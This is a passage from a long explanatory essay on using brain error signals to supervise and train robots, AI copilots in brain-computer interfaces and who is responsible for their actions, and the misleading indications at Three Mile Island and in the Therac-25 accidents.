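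Most of the correction probably came from the gestures. Changing the target always required a gesture, whether or not the computer had detected an error potential, and the brain signal could at most stop the arm sooner. The group did not test supervision by gesture alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would have remained without the EEG cap.

A milder response, such as slowing down briefly, would do little harm if the alarm were false. Electronics For You's *Robots That Catch Mistakes Early* describes a system under development at Oklahoma State University in which an error potential can make a robot slow down, stop or hand back control.

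### Training robots with error signals

A veto affects only one action, but error potentials could also shape what a robot does in future, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Choosing the reward is often the difficult part. If the program receives one only when it finishes the task, it has almost nothing to learn from at first. A reward for every step works better, but an engineer has to design it for each task. Error potentials from a person watching the robot could supply the reward instead. Earlier researchers had tried this mostly in simple tasks such as navigation, and some had used live signals.

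Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a harder task in which a robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. At each reading of the observer's brain signals, the computer estimated the probability *p* that the observer had perceived an error and added a weighted 1 − *p* to the reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in 0% when trained with a reward only for success and a penalty for collisions, and in 54% when trained with an engineer's step-by-step reward.

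The arm was simulated, and nobody watched it. The brain signals were real, but they came from an older public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so a program had to pair their recorded reactions with the arm's movements. The result is good evidence that a reward as unreliable as a decoded brain signal can still train a robot. It doesn't show whether a person who watched the arm for 150,000 steps would keep producing useful reactions.

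A second study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the same recordings and a similar simulated arm, but trained it for longer. Success rose from 22% without the brain signal to 37% with it. However, 37% was the best result from five weights given to the signal, and at the highest weight success fell to 14%. Results also varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, that the ranking of the middle weights is unreliable. In the earlier study, the highest weight gave the best results, though that study calculated the reward differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the first experiment, reports that for some of the 12 people the computer recognised errors only slightly better than chance.

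Live recordings from a busier task were less encouraging. In *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026), people played a shooting game in which they lost points for hitting a friendly target. The average brain response to these shots had the expected pattern on the scalp, but the difference from correct shots was not statistically significant. If the signal is this weak after averaging, it will be hard for a computer to use after a single shot.

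Other researchers use near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) proposes this measure as a finer-grained alternative to a yes-or-no error signal, since it might show how well a machine is doing. A follow-up, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), calls the mapping from brain signals to performance a first step. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) used such signals to train robot behaviour, again from a limited set of stored recordings. Blood flow takes seconds to change, so the signal could help to train a robot but would come too late to veto a movement.

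### Mistakes that produce no error potential

Iturrate and colleagues describe the error potential as the brain's response to a difference between the expected and actual outcomes. It therefore depends on what the person can see. The owner of the garage door with the green lamp would press "close", see the lamp light up as expected, and have no error potential even though the door was still open. The 2005 veto has a similar gap because the person reacts to a command on a screen before the robot moves. The veto tests only whether the interface understood the command, so it would miss a wheel that jammed after the person agreed with "turn left". The observers in the MIT experiments watched the arm itself, which closes this gap for movements in plain view.

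A person also has to know the right action. In the MIT experiments a lamp indicated the correct target, and Iturrate and colleagues marked the robot's possible destinations in green, yellow and red. A supervisor who doesn't understand a fault in a chemical process will not react to it. If a robot takes a better route than its supervisor expected, the supervisor's surprise may look like an objection, and a veto based on it would cancel a good decision.

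To find the signal, the computer must also know to within a fraction of a second when the person saw the mistake. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues fixed a switch under Baxter's arm for this purpose, because software could not time the start of the movement precisely enough. An error that becomes visible an hour later cannot be timed this way, and by then it may be too late to cancel the action.

Inattention is another problem. DelPreto and colleagues removed the trials in which people said they had been distracted, and the 2017 analysis left out a participant who had been meditating. Those choices are reasonable in a laboratory study, but real use would include a night-shift supervisor's lapses. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display, which Bainbridge took from vigilance studies, also applies to a person wearing an EEG cap.

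According to MIT News, the researchers expected to extend their method to more complex choices because error potentials are proportional to how bad the robot's mistake is. Single trials give only weak support for this proportionality. Iturrate and colleagues could tell errors from correct movements about 80% of the time, but small errors from large ones only 58% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reward in the robot-training studies is also graded, but it reflects the computer's confidence that an error occurred, not how serious the error was.

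Gil's suggestion that an unsure robot could provoke a second reaction is more promising. In the example with a 20% error rate, a vetoed command has only a 55% chance of being wrong. If a second reading is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, a second veto raises that chance to 85%.

The other answer is to combine the brain signal with deliberate correction, as in the 2018 experiment. DelPreto told The Robot Report, in *Controlling robots with brainwaves, hand gestures* (2018), that the combination picks up people's natural gestures "along with their snap decisions about whether something is going wrong". If the computer misreads the brain signal, the person can see the robot continue and correct it with a flick of the wrist. The combination doesn't help when the person misses a mistake, because the gesture and the error potential both depend on the person seeing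 it.

Brain-signal feedback may help people notice more errors. Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors* describes an experiment in which people received live feedback on the part of their error potential linked to conscious awareness of a mistake. They became better at detecting small mismatches between their movements and what they saw, including some that ordinary practice had not taught them to notice.

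## AI assistance in brain-computer interfaces, and whose action it was

An error potential can correct a brain-controlled machine only after the machine has started to do the wrong thing. An AI program can prevent many of these mistakes by estimating what the person wants and supplying part of the movement. Engineers call this shared control, because the person's command and the machine's estimate together determine the action. Shared control makes brain-computer interfaces much easier to use, but it's then hard to tell from the result how much the person did.

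### The UCLA copilots

Almost fifty years after Vidal's maze, another group at UCLA built an interface with two AI "copilots", one for a cursor and one for a robotic arm. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) first described it in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

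Four people took part, three of them healthy and one with no movement in his legs after a spinal cord injury. He tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and the computer translated his EEG into left, right, up and down. The researchers trained the decoder to ignore eye movements, unlike the 1976 system, which detected where people were looking. For example, they asked for a left-leg attempt while the target was at the upper right. They also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but went no further with them because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well, so the results describe only people for whom the basic method already worked.

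In the cursor task, a person had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The centre was a ninth target, to which the cursor returned between attempts. The copilot had the positions of all nine but no information about which one was lit. It worked as follows:

1. Twenty times a second, the copilot received the cursor's position and the velocity that the decoder had read from the EEG.
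2. From the path so far, it gave each target a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Each target pulled on the cursor according to its weight, like an electric charge, and the pulls added up to a second velocity.
4. The computer moved the cursor at 0.6 times the decoded velocity plus 0.3 times the copilot's.

The group trained the copilot by reinforcement learning on simulated users, rewarding it for moving towards the correct target, so no person had to take part in the 1.2 million training steps.

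With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets 3.9 times as fast and the other participants 2.1 times as fast, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. (The 2024 version gave 4.3 and 2.3.) People could mostly steer to a target by themselves, and most of the gain came from the copilot helping them stop there. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the cursor took to touch the target, but the median time then spent slipping off and coming back fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

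The arm copilot was simpler. A camera and an object-recognition program located coloured blocks on a table and the crosses on which the person had to put them. The person steered the arm over the table. Whenever it came within 2.54 cm of a block, the copilot grasped the block, and it put the block down within the same distance of a cross. It made no estimate of which block the person wanted. Without the copilot, the person had to keep the arm over one spot for four seconds to trigger a grasp. The supplement to the published paper gives the number of successes when people had to move one named block to one named cross:

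| | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer task, people moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), and 93% of his blocks ended on the right cross. He could correct mistakes along the way, which helps explain why he did much better than in the short task. The evidence that he could not use the arm unaided comes from the short task, the only one in which the group compared the two modes.

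In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández notes that the study had a single patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. He also writes that the assistance works "without taking control away from the user". Lee and colleagues are less sure and warn that sharing control may reduce people's autonomy and frustrate them. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control, even though a highly autonomous system could outperform them.

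### Inferring intention from an assisted movement

A general formula for shared control is

action = (1 − a) × user + a × machine

where *a* is the machine's share, from 0 for no assistance to 1 for full automation. The cursor copilot's weights of 0.6 and 0.3 correspond to an *a* of one third. This understates its influence near a target, because the pull roughly doubles each time the distance halves, until the cursor is almost at the centre.

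Suppose a person has tea on the right and water on the left, and wants tea 80% of the time. A robotic arm treats "right" as +1 and "left" as −1, and its decoder reads the person's choice correctly 70% of the time. The machine has learned the person's habit and always proposes +1. If *a* is 0.9 and the decoder reads "left", the result is

0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (+1) = +0.8

and the arm still goes right. It fetches tea every time, which is correct 80% of the time, whereas the unassisted arm is correct only 70% of the time. But the assisted arm's movement gives no information about what the person wanted. The chance that they wanted tea is 80% before the arm moves and 80% after. When the unassisted arm goes to the tea, that chance rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. The assisted arm has the better record and would never bring this person water.

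The priors of the 1976 "smart mouse" raised people's scores in a similar way. The UCLA cursor copilot had no such habits to draw on and could distinguish the lit target from the other seven around the circle only by the cursor's movement. A cursor settling on the lit target was therefore good evidence that the system had detected the person's intention, even if the copilot had done much of the fine positioning. The scores did not count detours, because a trial ended only when the cursor held the right target or time ran out. Lee and colleagues want future copilots to use context as well, such as people's habit of picking up cups to drink from them. This would probably produce more correct movements, but each one would be weaker evidence of what the person had wanted.

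Mistakes are just as hard to attribute. In four of the paralysed participant's seven long sequences, the arm chose what to grasp using a scoring rule that took account of its direction of travel. In one of these, the rule made the arm pass over the correct block and pick up a wrong one, which anyone watching would have taken for bad steering by the participant.

### Whether people can tell

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, tested how well people can judge their own part in such a movement. Fifteen healthy people followed an arrow cue to imagine clasping their left or right hand, and a computer used their EEG to move a cursor left or right. The researchers sent home anyone who could not learn to control it. They then delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, reversed its direction, or moved it at random. After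 each trial, people reported, yes or no, whether they had felt in control.

People said yes in 84% of trials when the cursor followed the decoded signal immediately, and in 58% at the longest delay. With a reversed cursor, they said yes in 20% to 34% of trials, depending on the delay. With a random cursor, they still said yes in 39%, although individuals varied widely.

The decoder performed about equally well in all these conditions, so its accuracy cannot explain the differences. People's answers depended on how much of the time the cursor moved the way the arrow had pointed. When it did so more than roughly two thirds of the time, they usually felt in control, whether the cursor was following their decoded signal or moving opposite to it. Decoding accuracy explained only 0.07% of the variation that remained. If the decoder misread a person and the reversal happened to correct the mistake,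 the person tended to claim the movement as their own.

This was a reasonable way to judge the outcome, since people knew which way they wanted the cursor to go and could see whether it went there. Their answers were a poor check on what had caused the movement, though. The experiment had no copilot, but it suggests that a copilot that usually takes the cursor to the right place would make people feel more in control even while it did most of the steering.

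In the interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users tended to feel that they had produced the output when it was the one they had in mind. Van Acken (2012), in *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, led people to believe that they were controlling a virtual hand whose movements were preprogrammed, so any control they reported was an illusion. Besides visual feedback, the method of control can affect the sense of agency. Nierula (2019), in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements*, had people control a virtual arm either by imagining the movement or through the brain's response to a visual stimulus. People felt more agency when they imagined moving, even though the intention and the resulting movement were the same with both methods.

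Evans and colleagues tested novices with EEG caps and suggested testing more skilled users. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* analyses experiments with a man with tetraplegia who was proficient with a brain implant. The implant reads intended movements from his motor cortex, and the system then stimulates his muscles to move his hand. In an earlier analysis, the same group found that activity in his motor cortex reflected whether the feedback matched the command, and varied with how much agency he reported. The new work examines brain rhythms before the movement, when visual feedback could not yet have affected them. A practised user may therefore have evidence beyond what a screen shows about whether an action was his own. However, the experiments involved only one man, and part of the activity that tracked his judgements was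 a response to feedback.

### Responsibility for a misread command

In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) imagine two men who each punch somebody during an argument and then say they didn't mean to. Sam used his own arm, while Bob used a robotic arm that he controls by vividly imagining a movement. Sam's excuse is hard to believe because people control their own arms so well. Bob's is more plausible because he may have pictured the punch involuntarily, the decoder may have mistaken another signal for a command, or a vague wish may have been close enough to a command to trigger the arm. Bob might not know which of these happened.

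Bob's limited control seems to make him less responsible. But he knew his control was limited, so using the arm near other people could have been reckless. Rainey and colleagues think the reason for using a device should also matter, since a person may need it for everyday life or use it only for recreation.

Ethicists have also proposed simpler rules. According to *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, some would hold users responsible for unintended actions, as drivers are for their cars or owners for their dogs, while others would treat such actions as flaws in the device. The comparison with dogs is useful because it separates who is liable for an action from who performed it. An owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog did the biting. A court could likewise make Bob pay for the injury without finding that he threw a punch.

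It is harder to say whether Bob threw a punch. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action (2020)* argues that behaviour through present interfaces does not count as intentional physical action under either causal or non-causal theories of action. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* proposes that responsibility should depend mainly on what the person intended, not on the outcome. That seems right in principle, but Bob's intention is in dispute. Luck is also a problem, because two people may have the same unwanted image of a punch, and only the one connected to a robotic arm will hit anybody. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* looks for a way to avoid the conclusion that such users deserve more blame because of factors beyond their control.

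*Understanding Technology, Changing the World (2021)*, an editorial, summarises a German survey in which respondents strongly supported holding users of brain-computer interfaces responsible. Users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least when an action fails or does harm. They may be sincere. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, people rarely felt that they had produced a movement in the wrong direction, even though the decoder had often read their brain signals correctly.

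Neither a sincere denial nor the movement alone is therefore strong evidence of whether the person meant it or the decoder was at fault. The device's error rate is more useful. The paralysed participant at UCLA failed in 22 of 32 short trials even with the copilot, through wrong choices or lack of time, so it would have been reasonable to believe him if he had said that he never meant to pick up a particular block. If a decoder issued a false command only once in a million movements, Bob's excuse would be nearly as weak as Sam's.

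### Confirmation, marking and logs

Designers could ask for confirmation before the machine acts. The UCLA arm task worked somewhat like this, since the arm would not grasp until the person had stayed in place for four seconds. The long task required at least eight grasps and placements, so a four-second hold before each would add 32 seconds. That is about 8% of the paralysed participant's median time of 392 seconds, and 24% of the healthy participants' 136 seconds.

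For the paralysed participant, the greater risk is that he could not confirm at all, since he never succeeded in the mode that required holding the arm in place. The hold may not have been the main obstacle. In that mode the arm also grasped wherever the person had held it, whereas the copilot aimed the grasp at the block. The group did not test a copilot that waited for a hold and then aimed the grasp. A veto based on error potentials would avoid the hold but cancel some correct commands. It makes sense to require confirmation before the arm lifts a pan of hot water and to skip it for a toy block.

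Visibly marking the machine's assistance would take less time. In the short arm task, Lee and colleagues told people whether the copilot was on so that they could adjust how they steered. A lamp could show this too, but not how much the copilot was contributing at any moment. For the cursor, the screen could show one arrow for the decoded velocity and another for the copilot's. The computer already calculates both velocities, so this would hardly slow it down, but reading the arrows would take some of people's attention off the target.

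Recording a log during the movement takes almost no resources. For each step, the cursor system would need to store the copilot's four inputs and nine target weights, which comes to 6,240 numbers for a full 24-second trial at 20 steps a second. Interpreting the log afterward is harder. An investigator could recalculate the path without the copilot's contribution, but only roughly, because the person would have reacted to a different path with different commands.

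The log would also record the person's command only as the decoder read it. If the person meant "left" and the decoder read "right", the log would list "right" as the person's command. An investigator could use the log to separate the copilot's contribution from the decoder's, but would need the person's confirmation or veto from the time of the action to judge whether the decoder had read the command correctly.

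## Wrong indications at Three Mile Island and in the Therac-25

In the UCLA experiments, a misread command caused a delay of a few seconds or a misplaced toy block. In two cases from the 1970s and 1980s, people relied on wrong indications from much more dangerous machines. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed an open valve was shut while their reactor lost its cooling water. Staff at several North American hospitals believed a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, had given patients too little radiation or none, when it had given them many times the prescribed dose.

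### The relief valve and its lamp

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water to between 500 and 600°F. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that water this hot stays liquid only under high pressure, as in a pressure cooker. A large tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi).

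If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. Steam and water escaped through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor. The valve was supposed to close once the pressure dropped. If it stuck open, operators could stop the leak by closing the block valve, a backup between the relief valve and the pressurizer.

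The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident of 28 March 1979. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and when the pressure reached 2,255 psi, the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

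Electric power opened the valve, so cutting the power was the command to close it. The lamp in the control room showed whether the power was on. When it indicated that the power had gone off, the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Like the garage door's green lamp, it showed only the command that had been sent, but the operators took it to show the valve's position.

According to the President's Commission, the plant had acquired this lamp only after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp could show that the control circuit was still holding the valve open, but not that the valve had jammed open after the power went off. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants supplied by the same company, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. Operators who knew about these failures would have had more reason to doubt the lamp.

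### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

Four men handled the first stage of the accident: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the foreman Fred Scheimann, and the operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. If the crew had left them running, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve open. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. Within a few minutes,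 Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began to drain water from the reactor.

The gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer, but that level no longer indicated how much water was in the reactor. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed liquid water up into the pressurizer, which filled as the reactor lost water. The control panel displayed pressure and temperature separately, but it did not directly show that the combination meant the water was boiling.

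In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, or an average of 320 gallons a minute. This includes the water that the operators drained on purpose. The emergency pumps would have supplied about three times as much water as the system was losing if they had run at full flow, but at the reduced flow they supplied less than a third of the loss.

Soon after 5 a.m., the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the shaking would cause damage and had switched off all four by 5:41. The top of the core then emerged from the water and became so hot that the metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen.

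On a conference call shortly after 6 a.m., Leland Rogers of Babcock & Wilcox asked whether anyone had closed the block valve. The operators closed it at 6:22, two hours and twenty-two minutes after the relief valve opened. The Commission could not establish whose idea this was. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

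The pressure began to rise, but the crew did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the twelve-foot core may have been above the water. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the President's Commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health. It estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and more otherwise.

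### Why the operators discounted the other evidence

The lamp was only one of many indications, and several of the others pointed to an open valve:

- The drain pipe was hot. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as a sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). Zewe remembered a reading of about 230°F, and recorded data show that the temperature reached 285°F. He put this down to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. The pipe had also been well above 130°F for weeks because a valve was leaking slightly, and Zewe had seen readings of around 200°F before.
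- Water collected in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building. An alarm signalled a high level at 4:11, and a call from a neighbouring building later reported more than six feet of water. Frederick checked the figure on the control room's computer and got the same answer. He did not know where the water came from, so he recommended switching off the sump pumps in case they were moving radioactive water out of the building.
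- The pressure in the reactor was falling. The rising level in the pressurizer seemed to rule out a shortage of water, and the crew had never seen the two together, either in the plant or in a simulator. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, had not seen it either.
- The containment building was growing hotter and its pressure was rising. The crew turned on its cooling equipment and fans.

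Only the drain pipe had an explanation that made it seem harmless. The crew treated the other signs as separate problems, each needing its own response. Switching off the sump pumps made sense if the worry was contamination, and turning on the fans if it was heat, but neither action dealt with the leak.

The drain pipe's temperature had become much less useful as a warning before the accident began. The plant had tolerated a leak for weeks, so readings near 200°F were normal, and a slightly higher one was weak evidence of a stuck valve. A reading of 285°F should have been stronger evidence, but nobody had given the operators adequate information about how hot the pipe would get after the valve opened normally. Still, Zewe's explanation implied that the pipe would cool once the valve had shut, so a temperature that stayed high would have counted against his explanation.

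The crew could also have quickly tested the lamp by closing the block valve. If the pressure then stopped falling, the relief valve had been open. Closing the block valve would have taken one action at the control panel, and the plant's procedure called for it at 130°F.

In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island, and the crew there worked out the problem from similar evidence. There too the level in the pressurizer rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the shift supervisor heard after 23 minutes that the pressure in the containment building was rising, realised that steam must be leaking into it, and called for the block valve to be closed. The reactor was running at only 9% power and suffered no serious damage.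 An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but the company sent no new instructions to the operators of its reactors.

At Three Mile Island, people later made the opposite mistake of disbelieving an instrument that was right. At 1:50 p.m., hydrogen exploded in the containment building. People in the control room heard a thud, and a chart recorded a sudden pressure rise of 28 psi. Rogers said they took the noise for a ventilation damper slamming. Michael Ross, a supervisor who looked at the chart within a minute or two, said they dismissed the reading as a possible instrument malfunction. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

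### The rule on valve position

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required a more direct signal. According to the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, every operating plant and every applicant for an operating licence had to provide a control-room indication of the position of the relief and safety valves. The NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* describes a related requirement that block valves be able to close, so that operators can isolate a relief valve that has stuck open.

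A position signal would have corrected the false belief that the relief valve was shut. But such a signal is still a self-report, and it can be wrong if the sensor fails or comes out of adjustment. In guidance to its inspectors, the NRC (1986) acknowledged that a remote indication might not match the valve's actual position, though it thought the chance should be small. The engineering code it cited requires someone to observe valves with remote indication at least once every two years to check that the signal is accurate. With checks two years apart, operators would rely on a faulty sensor for a year on average, assuming that it was equally likely to fail at any time between checks and that nothing else revealed the fault.

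Operators can also miss a correct indication. During the accident, two closed valves that should have been open blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and two lamps correctly showed that they were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed. The Commission concluded that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

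The new rule also did not deal with the pressurizer gauge, which was at least as important as the lamp. The operators cut the emergency flow because the gauge reading led them to think the system was too full. If they had known that the relief valve was open, they would probably have closed the block valve much sooner, but a leak elsewhere in the steam space at the top of the pressurizer could still have produced the same misleading level.

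### How software replaced the Therac's interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, an accelerator that treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six people. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software.

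For tumours near the skin, the machine used electrons directly, and magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current used in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, the beam could kill the patient.

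Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were developed from machines that had worked without a computer. They kept those machines' hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from coming on when something is out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of these checks and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from older code.

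AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, and gave no justification for the number.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that later killed two patients in Texas who were treated with the Therac-25. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when new students were using it, then hardly at all for months. After the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced some of the blown fuses to the error. It had been only a nuisance because independent circuits kept the beam off each time. AECL removed that protection from the Therac-25, and nobody seems to have asked beforehand what it was protecting against.

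### The underdose on the console

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared a man for his ninth treatment after surgery on his back. She typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that she should have typed "e" for electrons, and corrected it. Most patients received X-rays, so this was a common slip. Her correction caused a fault in the following way:

1. The first entry was complete, so the software began to set the beam for X-rays. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.
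2. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
3. One part of the software read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
4. The part that set the beam had stopped looking for changes, so it kept the settings for X-rays.
5. Nothing in the software compared the turntable with the beam settings, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

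The screen therefore had the same defect as the lamp at Three Mile Island. It showed the treatment the operator had asked for, while the beam was set for a different one.

The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. A sheet attached to the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. From the displayed 6 units, it seemed to be too low, so she pressed the key to continue, as operators normally did. The machine fired again and displayed the same underdose.

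The prescribed dose was 180 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the man had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in the centre of the treated area in less than a second, or 92 to 139 times the prescribed dose. The console's reading of 6 units corresponded to about 5 rads, so it was too low by a factor of at least 3,000.

The dose reading came from ion chambers, sensors that measure radiation by the electric charge it releases in a gas. In normal electron treatment, the magnets spread a weak beam across the chamber. At Tyler, a beam with the much stronger X-ray current arrived in one narrow spot. The dense ionisation saturated the chambers, so their output no longer rose with the radiation and the machine calculated a low dose. The software had no warning for this condition.

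Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had the same problem when he and the operator recreated the fault. He first measured about 804 rads, then realised that his ion chamber had saturated. After extending its range, he found a dose of over 4,000 rads, and AECL measured 25,000 on its own machine. Hager's chamber was separate from the Therac-25 but shared the weakness that caused the machine's wrong reading, so at first it was not a fully independent check.

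### What the patients said

Patients felt the overdoses, and their accounts did not depend on the machine's readings. At Tyler, the man felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him, and he pounded on the treatment room door. The operator sat outside the shielded room and could normally see and hear patients through a camera and an intercom, but that day the camera's display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

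A doctor suspected an electric shock and sent him home. Staff used the machine for the rest of the day. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and then the man moaning for help. Hager took the machine out of service immediately. Both men died of their injuries.

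Leveson and Turner describe similar disbelief at other hospitals. The table gives their figures for all six accidents. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Place and date | Console display | Estimated dose in rads | First explanation of the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | No printout | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The patient's disease or a normal reaction |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | No dose | 13,000–17,000 | Overdose suspected after three days; AECL blamed a switch |
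| Yakima, December 1985 | Not known | Lower than in 1987 | Possibly a heating pad, then "cause unknown" |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 6 of 202 units | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Malfunction 54 | 4,000–25,000 in re-creations | Overdose |
| Yakima, January 1987 | No dose from the treatment | 8,000–10,000 | Overdose |

In Marietta, Georgia, a patient told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. When staff in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL about a patient with striped burns, the company answered that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the burns. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer.

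A single burn could have several causes, and the Yakima staff checked some of them, X-raying the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes on the patient's skin. But a third unexplained burn from the same model is much stronger evidence of a fault in the machine than the first. AECL was best placed to connect the cases, but it assured each hospital that the machine was safe. The hospitals mostly learned of other accidents through personal contacts and had no evidence to challenge this assurance.

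### Putting the interlocks back

After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator and the hospital's lawyer asked for one too. AECL changed the switches and software instead. It claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, even though it was not sure what had caused the accident.

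The device would probably not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable there was in the correct position for electrons and the beam was wrong. It would have been more useful in the second Yakima accident, when the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient, with a mirror in the beam's path. Because nobody expected a beam in that position, it had no ion chamber, and the console showed no dose.

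The software should have detected the misplaced turntable, but it skipped the position check whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The chance on any one pass was only 0.4%, but the software made several hundred passes each time it set up a treatment.

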